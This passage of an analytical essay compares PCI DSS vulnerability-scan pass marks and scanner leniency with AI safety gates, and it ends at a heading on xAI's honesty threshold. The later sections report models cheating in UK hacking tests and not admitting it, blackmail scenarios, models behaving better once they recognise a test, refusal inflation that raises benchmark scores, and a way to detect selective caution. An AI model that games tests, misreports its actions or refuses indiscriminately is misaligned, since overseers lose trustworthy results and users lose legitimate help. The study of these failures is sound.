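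The rival rule may stop noticeably fewer attacks than the 4.0 rule, a drawback that Allodi and Massacci play down. They measured the volume of attacks each rule would have stopped on a logarithmic scale, where one extra point means ten times as many attacks. The 4.0 rule reached 6.8 and the rival 6.7. That difference means the rival would have stopped about a fifth fewer attacks, though because both figures are rounded, the true shortfall could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. Some firms would accept that in return for two fifths less work, but a bank that bears part of the cost of a breach might not.

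These results suggest that the 4.0 rule wastes effort more often than it misses attacks. Few attacks used flaws scored below 4.0, so it is probably rare for a merchant to leave an exploited flaw open because it scored 3.8. More often, a merchant delays an urgent repair while making many pointless ones. The attack records date from 2009 to 2012 and come from people's own computers, not web servers, so the results could differ for the machines that an ASV scans.

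### Predicting attacks instead

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) was designed to rank flaws by the estimated probability that attackers will exploit them within the next 30 days (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*). A machine-learning model recalculates the estimate daily from information such as the software's maker, the flaw's age, online discussion, published attack code and the CVSS answers.

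In *Introducing EPSS v4*, Empirical Security, the company that develops the model, tested the rule "repair everything at CVSS 7.0 or above" on about 239,000 CVEs. The rule selected 50.7% of all flaws (its effort) and 74.6% of the flaws that attackers exploited (its coverage). About 6% of the flaws it selected were exploited (its efficiency). Choosing the same number of flaws at random would have given about 51% coverage. With EPSS, a firm could get roughly the same coverage as the CVSS rule with 6% effort and 47% efficiency.

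That is an eightfold saving, but the company has an interest in the result and chose a fairly easy test. It was easy because it included old flaws that attackers may have been using for years, and past attacks are a good guide to future ones. New flaws are harder to rank because there is less evidence about them.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran a harder and more independent test. They reconstructed the scores of newly published CVEs as they stood 30 days after publication and gave each system a fixed budget of 5% of the flaws. They then counted how many of the selected flaws entered the US government's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities during the next 180 days:

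| CVEs published | Flaws compared | Flaws each system could select | Later listed as exploited | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 38,368 | 1,919 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| 1 January to 31 March 2026 | 15,141 | 758 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

EPSS did much better than CVSS at listing exploited flaws in 2025, while CVSS listed one more than EPSS in early 2026. Chance could easily explain that lead, since the later period had only 11 exploited flaws. EPSS is a better guide than CVSS, but a firm that relied on it alone would still miss a lot, because more than half of the exploited flaws in each period were on neither list.

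The CVSS result also depended on how the researchers broke ties. In 2025, 1,678 of the 1,919 places went to flaws that scored 9.8, and the researchers broke the tie by taking the earliest published. Other choices among the tied flaws could have given CVSS three to nine catches in 2025, still well short of 16, and one to five in 2026. A pass mark of 4.0 creates a far bigger tie, because it puts nearly the whole catalogue into one group.

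CVE-2025-68613 shows that a flaw's CVSS score and EPSS probability can move in opposite directions. A week after publication, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS probability of 3.5%, and both systems selected it. By day 30, the National Vulnerability Database had assigned its own score of 8.8, which took it off the CVSS list, while the flaw's EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%. The flaw entered the government's catalogue in March 2026.

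How soon a merchant fixes flaws may matter as much as the order in which it fixes them. Of the flaws in the 2025 group, 92 were in the catalogue by day 30, before the comparison began, and only 40 joined in the following six months. A merchant that waits for its quarterly scan to find new flaws could be too late for many of the dangerous ones, whichever score it uses.

A fifth version of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026, too late for this comparison. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it scored 0.633 on the company's own measure of ranking accuracy, up from 0.514. Random guessing would score about 0.025 on that measure, and a perfect model would score 1. The company did not publish a new comparison of EPSS and CVSS on coverage and efficiency.

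### Why EPSS would make an awkward pass mark

EPSS doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do or account for a firm's own defences, as Koscinski and colleagues point out, so it doesn't measure risk either. In the invented example, suppose that an attack through A would do ten times as much damage as any other. Expected damage before the scan would then be 1.06 times the damage from an ordinary attack if the merchant repaired C, D and A in that order, but 0.96 times if it repaired C, A and B, so it would do better to let severity influence its second repair.

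EPSS can also underestimate a threat. Renney and colleagues criticise it for giving only a 21% probability to CVE-2025-0411, a flaw in the file-compression program 7-Zip, when attackers were already exploiting the flaw against Ukrainian organisations. That forecast was plainly too low, but it may still have ranked the flaw high enough, since a probability of 3.5% put CVE-2025-68613 among the top 5% of new flaws later that year.

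The daily changes help a technician decide what to do next, but if the scores were used as a gate, a shop could pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday without changing anything on its server. It would also have difficulty contesting the result, because FIRST doesn't share the model or the underlying data. With CVSS, the shop can at least check the calculation by hand.

### What merchants actually repair

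All of this evidence comes from applying rules to lists of vulnerabilities. None of the studies followed merchants to see which flaws they repaired, in what order, or which they left alone because the scan didn't require a repair. It is reasonable to infer from the rule that PCI DSS shifts work towards flaws scoring 4.0 or higher, but there is almost no direct evidence that it does.

Scanning companies probably have records that would let a researcher compare how long merchants take to repair flaws scored 3.9 and flaws scored 4.0. The two groups should be almost equally dangerous, so a sharp drop in repair time at 4.0 would be strong evidence that merchants are responding to the pass mark rather than the danger. The same comparison inside merchants' networks, where 4.0 has no special meaning, would show whether the drop had some other cause.

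The few studies of PCI DSS itself mostly don't address what merchants fix first. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) tested six PCI scanners on purpose-built websites and found that all six would certify sites that were still vulnerable. The result shows that a site can pass with serious problems, but it doesn't show how merchants choose what to repair.

A pass mark can only distort the priorities of firms that try to meet it, and many firms don't fully comply with PCI DSS. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, cite Verizon figures showing that full compliance fell from 43.4% of organisations in 2020 to 14.3% in 2023. They regard the 2023 figure as a temporary dip while firms prepared for version 4 of the standard, and prefer the 2022 figure of 32.4%. They blame low compliance on weak enforcement, partly because the bank that enforces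 the standard on a merchant also wants to keep that merchant as a customer. Full compliance covers all twelve requirements, so a firm can fall short and still pass its scans.

### Whether compliant firms have fewer breaches

Several surveys link compliance with fewer breaches. Verizon found that breached organisations were 50% less likely to be compliant than its ordinary PCI clients (Prince, 2010, *Verizon: PCI-Compliant Businesses See Fewer Data Breaches*). In a 2011 Ponemon Institute survey, 64% of compliant organisations had gone two years without a breach of card data, compared with 38% of non-compliant ones (Dark Reading). Yet 88% of respondents did not agree that compliance reduced breaches (Global Security Mag, *New Study Finds PCI DSS Compliant Companies Suffer Fewer Data Breaches*).

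These differences are large, but they don't show that compliance prevented breaches. A firm with a competent security team is more likely both to comply and to keep attackers out. The Ponemon survey relied on firms' own reports, and its sponsor, Imperva, sells security products. Firms that watch their systems closely may also detect more breaches, which would make the true benefit of compliance larger than it looks.

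Records of who complies may not be reliable either. Digital Transactions reports that Visa's figures showed 88% compliance among merchants with 1 million to 6 million Visa transactions a year, while a survey of 25 acquirers estimated 69%. A consultant who oversaw the survey attributed much of the difference to what acquirers report, or over-report, to Visa.

According to Vijayan (2015), the PCI Security Standards Council went further and argued that nobody can breach a fully compliant company, so any breached company cannot have been compliant. No evidence could disprove this. Vijayan admits that the argument sounds circular but notes that Verizon, in three years of data, found no company that was fully compliant when it was breached. This gives the claim some support, but full compliance is uncommon, and investigators who examine a firm after a breach have good reason to look for lapses.

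Even if PCI DSS were proven to reduce breaches, that would not show that the 4.0 pass mark helped. The standard also covers passwords, encryption, staff access and much else, any of which could account for the reduction.

### The case for a crude floor

The best defence of the pass mark is that it makes neglectful firms fix some of their flaws. In the invented example, a merchant that would otherwise repair nothing has to fix A, B and C, which cuts its expected attacks from 0.34 a month to 0.11. Fixing flaws in order of likelihood would be better still, but a firm that has never looked at its flaws won't do that, so for such a firm the alternative to this crude rule is no rule.

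A fixed score is also easy to check. Allodi (2020) calls the card industry's threshold arbitrary and "far from optimal" for assessing risk, and his own research shows how much effort it wastes. Even so, he accepts that it is easy to define as a requirement for a broad industry.

The defence of the pass mark is strongest for small merchants. If a scan finds three failing flaws and the shop's web company can fix them all in an afternoon, the order of repairs doesn't matter and little effort is wasted. The defence is weaker for a large firm with hundreds of findings and a capable security team, because the rule can pull that team away from more urgent work. Some US federal rules no longer use severity to prioritise repairs, but PCI DSS applies the same external pass mark to both kinds of firm.

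A large firm can limit the harm by fixing every flaw scored 4.0 or higher by the deadline but using evidence of attacks to decide which to fix first, as the third merchant in the example does. It would still need a reason other than the scan to fix the occasional dangerous flaw scored below 4.0.

### Whether AI safety work moves to what is scored

An AI gate that averages its results could distort repairs more than the card scan does, because the developer could choose which failures to fix, while a merchant has to fix every vulnerability that fails the scan. Suppose a model refuses 930 of 1,000 harmful requests and has to refuse 950. Its developer needs to fix only 20 of the 70 failures. If the easiest 20 are requests for insults, the model can pass without the developer fixing any that involve weapons.

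There is little direct evidence that developers are moving people or computing power away from harms that benchmarks leave out. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose closely with models' general ability, so a developer could appear to make progress on safety just by building a more capable model. That is a reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that developers neglected the harms that weren't measured. The models they tested are also well out of date.

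A convincing test would need measurements from before and after a gate took effect. For example, an independent tester could measure ten harmful behaviours in several developers' models, and a regulator could then set pass marks for five of them. If only those five improved in the next models, the gate would be the likely cause. The tester would have to keep the other five secret, or developers might work on them too. China's regulator could probably run a test like this, since it already tests models with its own questions.

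### Pressure on judgement

A gate can distort judgement as well as effort. A merchant who repairs B and leaves D has put effort into the wrong problem. Distorted judgement means reaching a convenient conclusion about an uncertain result, such as deciding that a model which nearly completed a dangerous task doesn't have the ability. A developer could divide its work sensibly and still make this mistake.

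The best-known account of this pressure comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stronger safeguards for models that reached certain levels of dangerous ability, and Anthropic had to pause if it couldn't provide them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

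Karnofsky was well placed to know about the pressure, and a company has no obvious reason to invent something so unflattering. But Karnofsky was also explaining why Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause from version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, and the account helps justify that decision. It is good evidence that the pressure existed but much weaker evidence that it did no harm, because people who make a judgement under pressure can't easily tell whether it affected them. Outsiders would need to look at the borderline cases to find out.

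The pressure to pass can bias test results even when everyone is honest. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each run of a test has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the developer accepts every reassuring result but repeats the test after an alarming one to rule out a mistake, it will conclude that the model is dangerous only if both runs detect the ability, which has a 64% chance of happening. The bias arises because the developer double-checks only the results that would cost it money, even though each repeat looks like ordinary scientific caution. It could avoid this by deciding in advance how many times to run the test.

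The wording of a rule also leaves room for judgement. Gallagher describes OpenAI's release in February 2026 of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had rated "High" for cybersecurity ability. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for such a model. The company argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators concluded that the wording was clear. Gallagher's article draws on the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety commitments and is openly critical of them, but the dispute shows how a developer can classify a model as dangerous and still avoid the expected consequence. Under PCI DSS, a merchant would have to persuade its ASV to accept such a reading.

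Anthropic changed its rule so that a pause is no longer automatic. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that it couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. The change gives Anthropic's evaluators less reason to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so their reports may well become more accurate, but an alarming report is also less likely to lead to a pause.

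## Gaming the test: firms, testers and models

Karnofsky described people trying to judge honestly under pressure. A gate also gives people a reason to look for ways to pass without reducing the danger. A firm can do this, as can the company that tests it, and an AI model may do it without anyone's instruction.

Gaming here means improving a test result by a method one knows does not reduce the risk. Honest optimisation means working on whatever the test measures in the belief that this reduces the risk, but it can produce an equally misleading score. An opportunity is a weakness in the rules that somebody could exploit but may not have. Most of the evidence about merchants concerns opportunities. The AI evidence includes more direct observations, though few show that anyone meant to deceive.

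### What a merchant could keep out of a scan

A merchant can legitimately shrink a scan by moving an old web server to a network with no route to its card data, which also makes the data safer. But it can get the same smaller scan by telling its ASV that the server is isolated without moving it. The ASV can't easily check from outside what the server connects to, so it has to rely on what the merchant says.

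The scan also shows only what was exposed while it ran. Suppose a merchant opens its customer database to the internet for a contractor, closes it the day before each quarterly scan and reopens it the day after. Criminals could reach the database for nearly the whole quarter, but the scan report would look the same as if the merchant had never exposed it. A merchant that closes the database before the scan and leaves it closed has also prepared for the scan, but in the way the card industry wants.

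Disputes are just as hard to interpret. A merchant that disputes many findings may be dishonest and submitting doctored configuration files as evidence, or its scanner may often be wrong. Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao came across a false alarm in 2019 while testing scanners for *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*. One scanner reported that their test shop was vulnerable to SQL injection because a page changed slightly when the scanner altered part of its URL. The shop was only recording the URL so that it could show the page again in another currency. The researchers rewrote the code anyway to get their certificate.

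Merchants can also mislead in the questionnaires they fill in about their own security. Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could automatically check the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the most comprehensive version for merchants. The accuracy of the other answers depended largely on the merchant's honesty and understanding of its own systems. The researchers found no stated legal penalty in the United States for cheating in the certification process, although a card brand might fine a merchant if a breach exposed its non-compliance. General fraud laws might still cover a false signature.

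Merchants could use any of these tricks, but it would be very hard to measure how often they do, because an honest merchant and a dishonest one can send their bank the same passing report.

### Publishing the best of many versions

Merchants gain little from sending their bank only the passing reports, because they normally have to fix a flaw before they can pass. An AI developer can gain more by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result.

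The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. The scores measure capability, or at least how much people like the answers, rather than safety, and no model needs a minimum score to go on sale. But a high place on the leaderboard brings publicity, so the site shows what developers do when a score is valuable to them.

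*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that developers could test several versions privately and choose which one to make public. Between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, it counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

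Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes competing models. As an experiment, they also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which operates the site, disagreed with much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error on the identical copies' scores overlapped. It also said that, under a policy it had published in March 2024, any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for. It argued that large companies submitted more versions because they develop more models.

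Both sides can be right about the 17-point gap. If the margins are the usual 95% ones, two identical models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a developer that publishes only its best score takes advantage of that noise. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena puts the gain at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, probably because more votes mean less noise. It also expects the gain to fade as people vote on the released model.

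On the site's Elo-style scale, even 22 points would raise a model's chance of beating an equal rival only from 50% to about 53%. This small advantage matters because many models have similar scores, and a new model gets most attention in its first days, before the extra votes have corrected the score.

Choosing the best of several versions that really differ can be honest optimisation, and LMArena considers it a good thing if its site helps developers find their best model. But outsiders see one score and don't know how many others the developer discarded. LMArena agreed that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected another 2,000 votes.

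Of the developers described here, Meta comes closest to proven gaming. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Meta acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 that it had optimised specifically for the leaderboard. The version without this tuning later did significantly worse, so the first score was a poor guide to the ordinary model of the same name.

A regulator could check for that kind of substitution. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared the answers that online AI services gave to 500 chosen questions with answers they had collected earlier, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The comparison shows whether a service still behaves like the model that was tested, provided the tester kept the original answers.

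When a developer runs its own gate, as xAI does with its honesty threshold, no outside operator has a record of the discarded versions. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's 27 versions only because the tests took place on a public website.

### Practising on the test

Developers can also train a model on material that resembles the test. Singh and colleagues measured the effect by training three copies of a small Cohere model, identical except for how much of their training data came from Chatbot Arena. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using another AI model as the judge. They also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects:

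| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly. LMArena objected that ArenaHard, unlike Chatbot Arena, has a fixed set of prompts and no human voters. Singh and colleagues had defended ArenaHard as a stand-in because its rankings correlate 98.6% with those from human votes. But that correlation comes from models in general and, as Goodhart's warning suggests, might not hold for a model trained on this kind of data. The experiment shows that such training can greatly improve results on a test like ArenaHard, but not how far the same model would climb on the public leaderboard.

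It also doesn't show that the improvement was worthless. A model could get better at answering the questions people type into a chatbot without learning more chemistry or law, and its MMLU score wouldn't reflect that.

New questions don't completely prevent practice either. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, yet 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A developer also gets more of these prompts by testing models privately. Cohere collected 5.9% of them with one private version on the site and 19.4% with three.

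The best evidence about practising on a safety test comes from Anthropic. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked with tests that put a model in a fictional situation and tempt it to do something seriously wrong. In these tests, the model has a chance to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22% of the time. The researchers then trained copies of it on different material, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

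| Extra training | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar situations in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| A similar amount, in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same improved material | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

If a regulator had set a pass mark of 5%, the last three copies would all have passed, and the last two would have looked equally safe. But training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate, broader set of automated audits. The copy trained to give advice had the best overall result on an older version of those audits, even though its training was much less like the test.

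Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They report a similar pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such cases. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways too, so the experiments on copies of one model are stronger evidence.

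Anthropic was trying in good faith to stop its models from blackmailing people, found that the obvious remedy was too narrow, and published the result. A developer facing a certification deadline might stop as soon as its model passed. It would not need to conceal anything, because training a model to behave well in dangerous situations sounds like what a regulator would want. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that developers will focus on whatever counts towards the pass mark, and it shows how well-intentioned training can make the score less informative.

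A developer can also raise some test scores more crudely, by making its model refuse more requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks reward a model for refusing harmful requests, while only one rewards it for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that scored higher on two of the refusal benchmarks tended to score lower on that one, with correlations of about −0.7. Suppose a model is changed to refuse more requests of every kind, and it gains 10 points on each of the five refusal benchmarks and loses 30 on the sixth. If the other two scores stay the same, the average of all eight rises by 2.5 points, although the model is no better at recognising danger and is less useful.

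The researchers don't accuse any developer of using this opportunity, and China's paired refusal tests would make it difficult to use. A very high score is also weak evidence by itself. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, suggests in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. But the test may also have become easy for the models.

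### Why a scanning company might go easy

A merchant pays its ASV and can switch to another. Suppose two ASVs charge the same price, but one demands five repairs and the other demands none. The merchant must pay for repairs now, while a breach may never happen and would partly hurt banks and cardholders. Many merchants can't tell whether a clean scan was thorough or careless, so even an honest owner may prefer the second ASV. Strict ASVs could therefore lose customers without anyone proposing to cheat.

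Rahaman and colleagues make this argument but didn't measure whether strict scanners lose business. The PCI Security Standards Council can counter the pressure to be lenient by warning an ASV or removing it from the approved list. The council told the researchers that it does so routinely, based on feedback from the ASVs' customers. This feedback probably works better against false alarms than against leniency, since a merchant that passed too easily may not know it and has little reason to complain.

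The council was also worried that scanning companies would game its entrance test. A company that learns which flaws the council has planted can tune its software to find those and little else. The council told the researchers that it keeps changing the test network for this reason. The network leaves out flaws that score below 4.0, the pass mark for merchants, so scanning companies don't have to show that they can find them.

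### Six scanners and one bad shop

To see how strict the scanners were, Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A scanner could in principle find 29 of them from outside, and by the researchers' reading of the rules, 26 of those had to be fixed before the shop could pass. They ordered a scan, fixed only what the scanner required and ordered another, until they had a certificate. They then counted the flaws that remained. The companies' terms prevented the researchers from naming them:

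| Scanner | Approved | Price | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left after certification | Reported but allowed to remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4, which share an engine | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 | 4 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 | 7 |

All six scanners certified a shop that still had serious flaws. Only certificates from approved companies count for PCI DSS, but the researchers had found some site owners using unapproved companies. A high price didn't guarantee a strict scan. Scanners 1 and 4 gave the same results at very different prices, and the $250 scanner left fewer flaws than the $2,995 one.

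The table also shows why a lenient scanner could attract customers. To satisfy Scanner 2, the researchers had to fix 21 flaws, including three that the rules didn't require. To satisfy Scanner 1 or Scanner 4, they had to fix only 10.

Missing a flaw isn't necessarily a sign of leniency. None of the six scanners found either of the two SQL injection flaws, though the shop's records show between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests from each. Two commercial website scanners also missed both flaws, and a free one found only one. Such flaws may be very hard to detect with a scanner that mustn't damage a working shop.

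A scanner that reports a flaw and then lets it pass is more suspicious, but even this can be an honest disagreement about severity. Every scanner detected that the server announced its software version, but only Scanner 2 required a repair. The researchers had scored this flaw at 5.3 with a CVSS calculator. However, the professionals surveyed by Wunder and colleagues rated the same kind of flaw inconsistently.

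The leniency about the open database is harder to excuse. All six scanners detected that anyone on the internet could connect to it, which is an automatic failure whatever the score, but only Scanners 2 and 5 failed the shop. Scanners 1 and 4 were approved companies, so they broke the council's rule by not failing it. They share an engine, so this may have been a single decision or mistake. The researchers showed that the companies were lenient in this case, but not that they did so to keep customers.

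The researchers then ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 real online shops. Of these, 1,031 (86%) had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. The researchers assumed most of the shops had passed a scan, because banks require it, but they didn't see the reports. Some banks may have let shops trade without a passing scan.

The 86% probably also depends heavily on a single kind of flaw. In 760 shops, or 63%, the site loaded code from elsewhere without checking whether anyone had altered it. The researchers scored this flaw at 9.8, but only one of the six scanners had reported it in the test shop. In 59 shops, or 5%, a database was open to the internet. This smaller figure is better evidence of failed enforcement, because those shops should have failed regardless of how the flaw was scored.

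### What AI evaluators depend on

A scanning company worries about losing a customer's fees, while an outside evaluator of frontier models also worries about losing access to the models. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that AI companies give this access voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side".

A developer can weaken a test by limiting evaluators' time and access. Some evaluators told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Researchers often have to share one connection, with a cap on each person's use. A short test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability, so the developer may get a reassuring report even from an honest evaluator.

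Thorough tests can also be too expensive for a small organisation. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, using serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

This evidence suggests that evaluators could be more dependent on the firms they test than ASVs are, though it doesn't show that any evaluator has softened a report. An ASV that annoys one merchant has thousands of other possible customers, but there are only a few developers of frontier models. The White House accord, for example, covers only six companies. Contracts that let evaluators publish their findings, like those OpenAI has signed, should somewhat reduce the pressure to soften reports.

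The closest AI counterpart to the scanning market may be in China, where a company can hire the firm that assesses its service against the national pass marks. Researchers could repeat the bad shop experiment there by submitting a deliberately unsafe model to several assessors and counting how many pass it.

Operators of public leaderboards also depend on the developers they rank, because people visit to try the best models. Singh and colleagues found that a single Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34% of a day's contests on Chatbot Arena, while the highest share for a model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. They regard this as favouritism that also gives the large companies more data. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Both accounts fit the figures, since LMArena could be sincere and its policy could still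 benefit the companies it most needs.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a flaw in a web server, a car can behave differently in a test than on the road. Gasser and colleagues recall that Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. The cars met the limits in the test, but the results were useless as a guide to their emissions on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency learned of the software in 2015.

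An AI model can also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. This recognition, called test awareness, may come from an unlikely story, an oddly convenient temptation or a question that resembles a known benchmark. A developer could exploit it deliberately, as Volkswagen did with software that detected emissions tests. A model could also come to behave better in tests without anyone intending it, because training rewards good behaviour in situations that the developer has set up, and the model may learn to behave well more reliably there than elsewhere.

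Test awareness matters to a compliance gate only if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it detects a test and in 10% otherwise. If it detects half of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 5.5%. If the next version detects 90% of them but is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to 1.9%. The model would look much safer to a regulator but would be no safer in use.

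Chan told Axios that models are learning to tell when evaluators are watching, but neither Chan nor Gasser and colleagues say how often this happens. A tester could count how often a model writes that it is in a test, but the count wouldn't show how often recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. A model might recognise a test without writing so, or write so and behave no differently.

A gap between results in a test and behaviour elsewhere doesn't prove that the model knew it was being tested either. Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect record on the blackmail test might come from narrow training alone. Details of the test can also change the result. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in one fictional scenario when the AI character had a name other than Claude. They suggest that the model became detached from the character Anthropic had trained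 it to be. If so, the rate of misbehaviour depended on how the testers wrote the story, whether or not the model suspected it was fictional.

Publishing a test makes models more likely to recognize it, because descriptions of it may end up in later models' training data. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic publicly described the blackmail scenario. Those models couldn't have learned about the scenario from that description, although they could still have recognized something so dramatic as a test. Testers of newer models can't rule out prior exposure this way.

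### Models that break the rules of a test

There are firm figures for a related behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, checked whether models kept to the rules in tests of hacking ability. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of text in a simulated computer system, and the tester specifies what it may and may not do. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute counted as cheating any shortcut to the goal that the rules banned or that went outside the scope of the task. It ran each model 475 times:

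| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

With 475 independent runs, each rate would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The difference between the highest and lowest rates is therefore probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes some of the actions as workarounds and others as things the rules explicitly prohibited.

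This is observed rule-breaking, which differs from behaving well because someone is watching. A model can take a forbidden shortcut without suspecting that it is in a test. The effect on the score also differs. If a model looks up the answer, the tester may credit it with hacking skill it doesn't have, which could make it look more dangerous than it is. That wouldn't help a developer trying to pass a gate for dangerous abilities. But in a safety test where success earns a pass, the same habit would help the model pass when it shouldn't.

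The UK AI Security Institute found that the models, when asked afterwards, didn't consistently acknowledge attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed. The institute thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules, so the figures don't show how often a model meant to deceive anyone.

### Catching good behaviour that is only for the test

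Testers may be able to detect some selective behaviour from the pattern of a model's answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues adapted a method from human exams, where a student who fails easy questions but passes hard ones may have copied some answers. They estimate the chance that a model gives the safe answer to a question as:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency to give safe answers, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Suppose a model with θ = 0 answers two questions with a = 2. Its chance of a safe answer is about 98% on the first question, where b = −2, and about 2% on the second, where b = 2. The chance that it fails the first and passes the second is about one in 3,000. One such pair could be a fluke, but many of them would suggest that the model wasn't treating all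 the questions alike.

To test this, the researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every question, some only for the category of harm where they were weakest, and some only when a particular phrase appeared. The researchers set the alarm to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. It caught 90% of the runs in which the model was cautious only in its weakest category and 97% of those in which a phrase triggered the caution. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because a consistently cautious model looks much like a safe one.

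Comparing a model with its own earlier results caught 84% of the consistently cautious runs. This works only if the earlier results reflect the model's normal behavior, and a model that has behaved unusually well in every test since its release would have no such results.

False alarms would also be a problem in certification. Suppose a regulator checks 200 models, of which 10 are selectively cautious, and the pattern test catches 9 of those. It would also flag about 19 of the 190 ordinary models, so about two thirds of the flagged models would be ordinary. The regulator could investigate flagged models further, but it would be unfair to fail a model because of a flag.

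The models in this experiment were following an instruction to be cautious, and nobody had trained them to avoid detection. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a scheming model, which hides its aims from its developers, might vary its answers in ways that are harder to detect. Their results show that testers can detect simple versions of this behaviour, but they don't show that any of the 192 models was gaming its safety tests.

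## xAI's honesty threshold, 2025 to 2026

Experiments can show how a safety score might mislead, but they don't show what a company does when its own rule would block a release. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now trades as SpaceXAI, provides a real case. In August 2025, it set a numerical limit on how often its Grok models could lie on a benchmark called MASK, and it later reported several models' results. The limit stayed in its published rules for a little over ten months.

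### How MASK counts a lie

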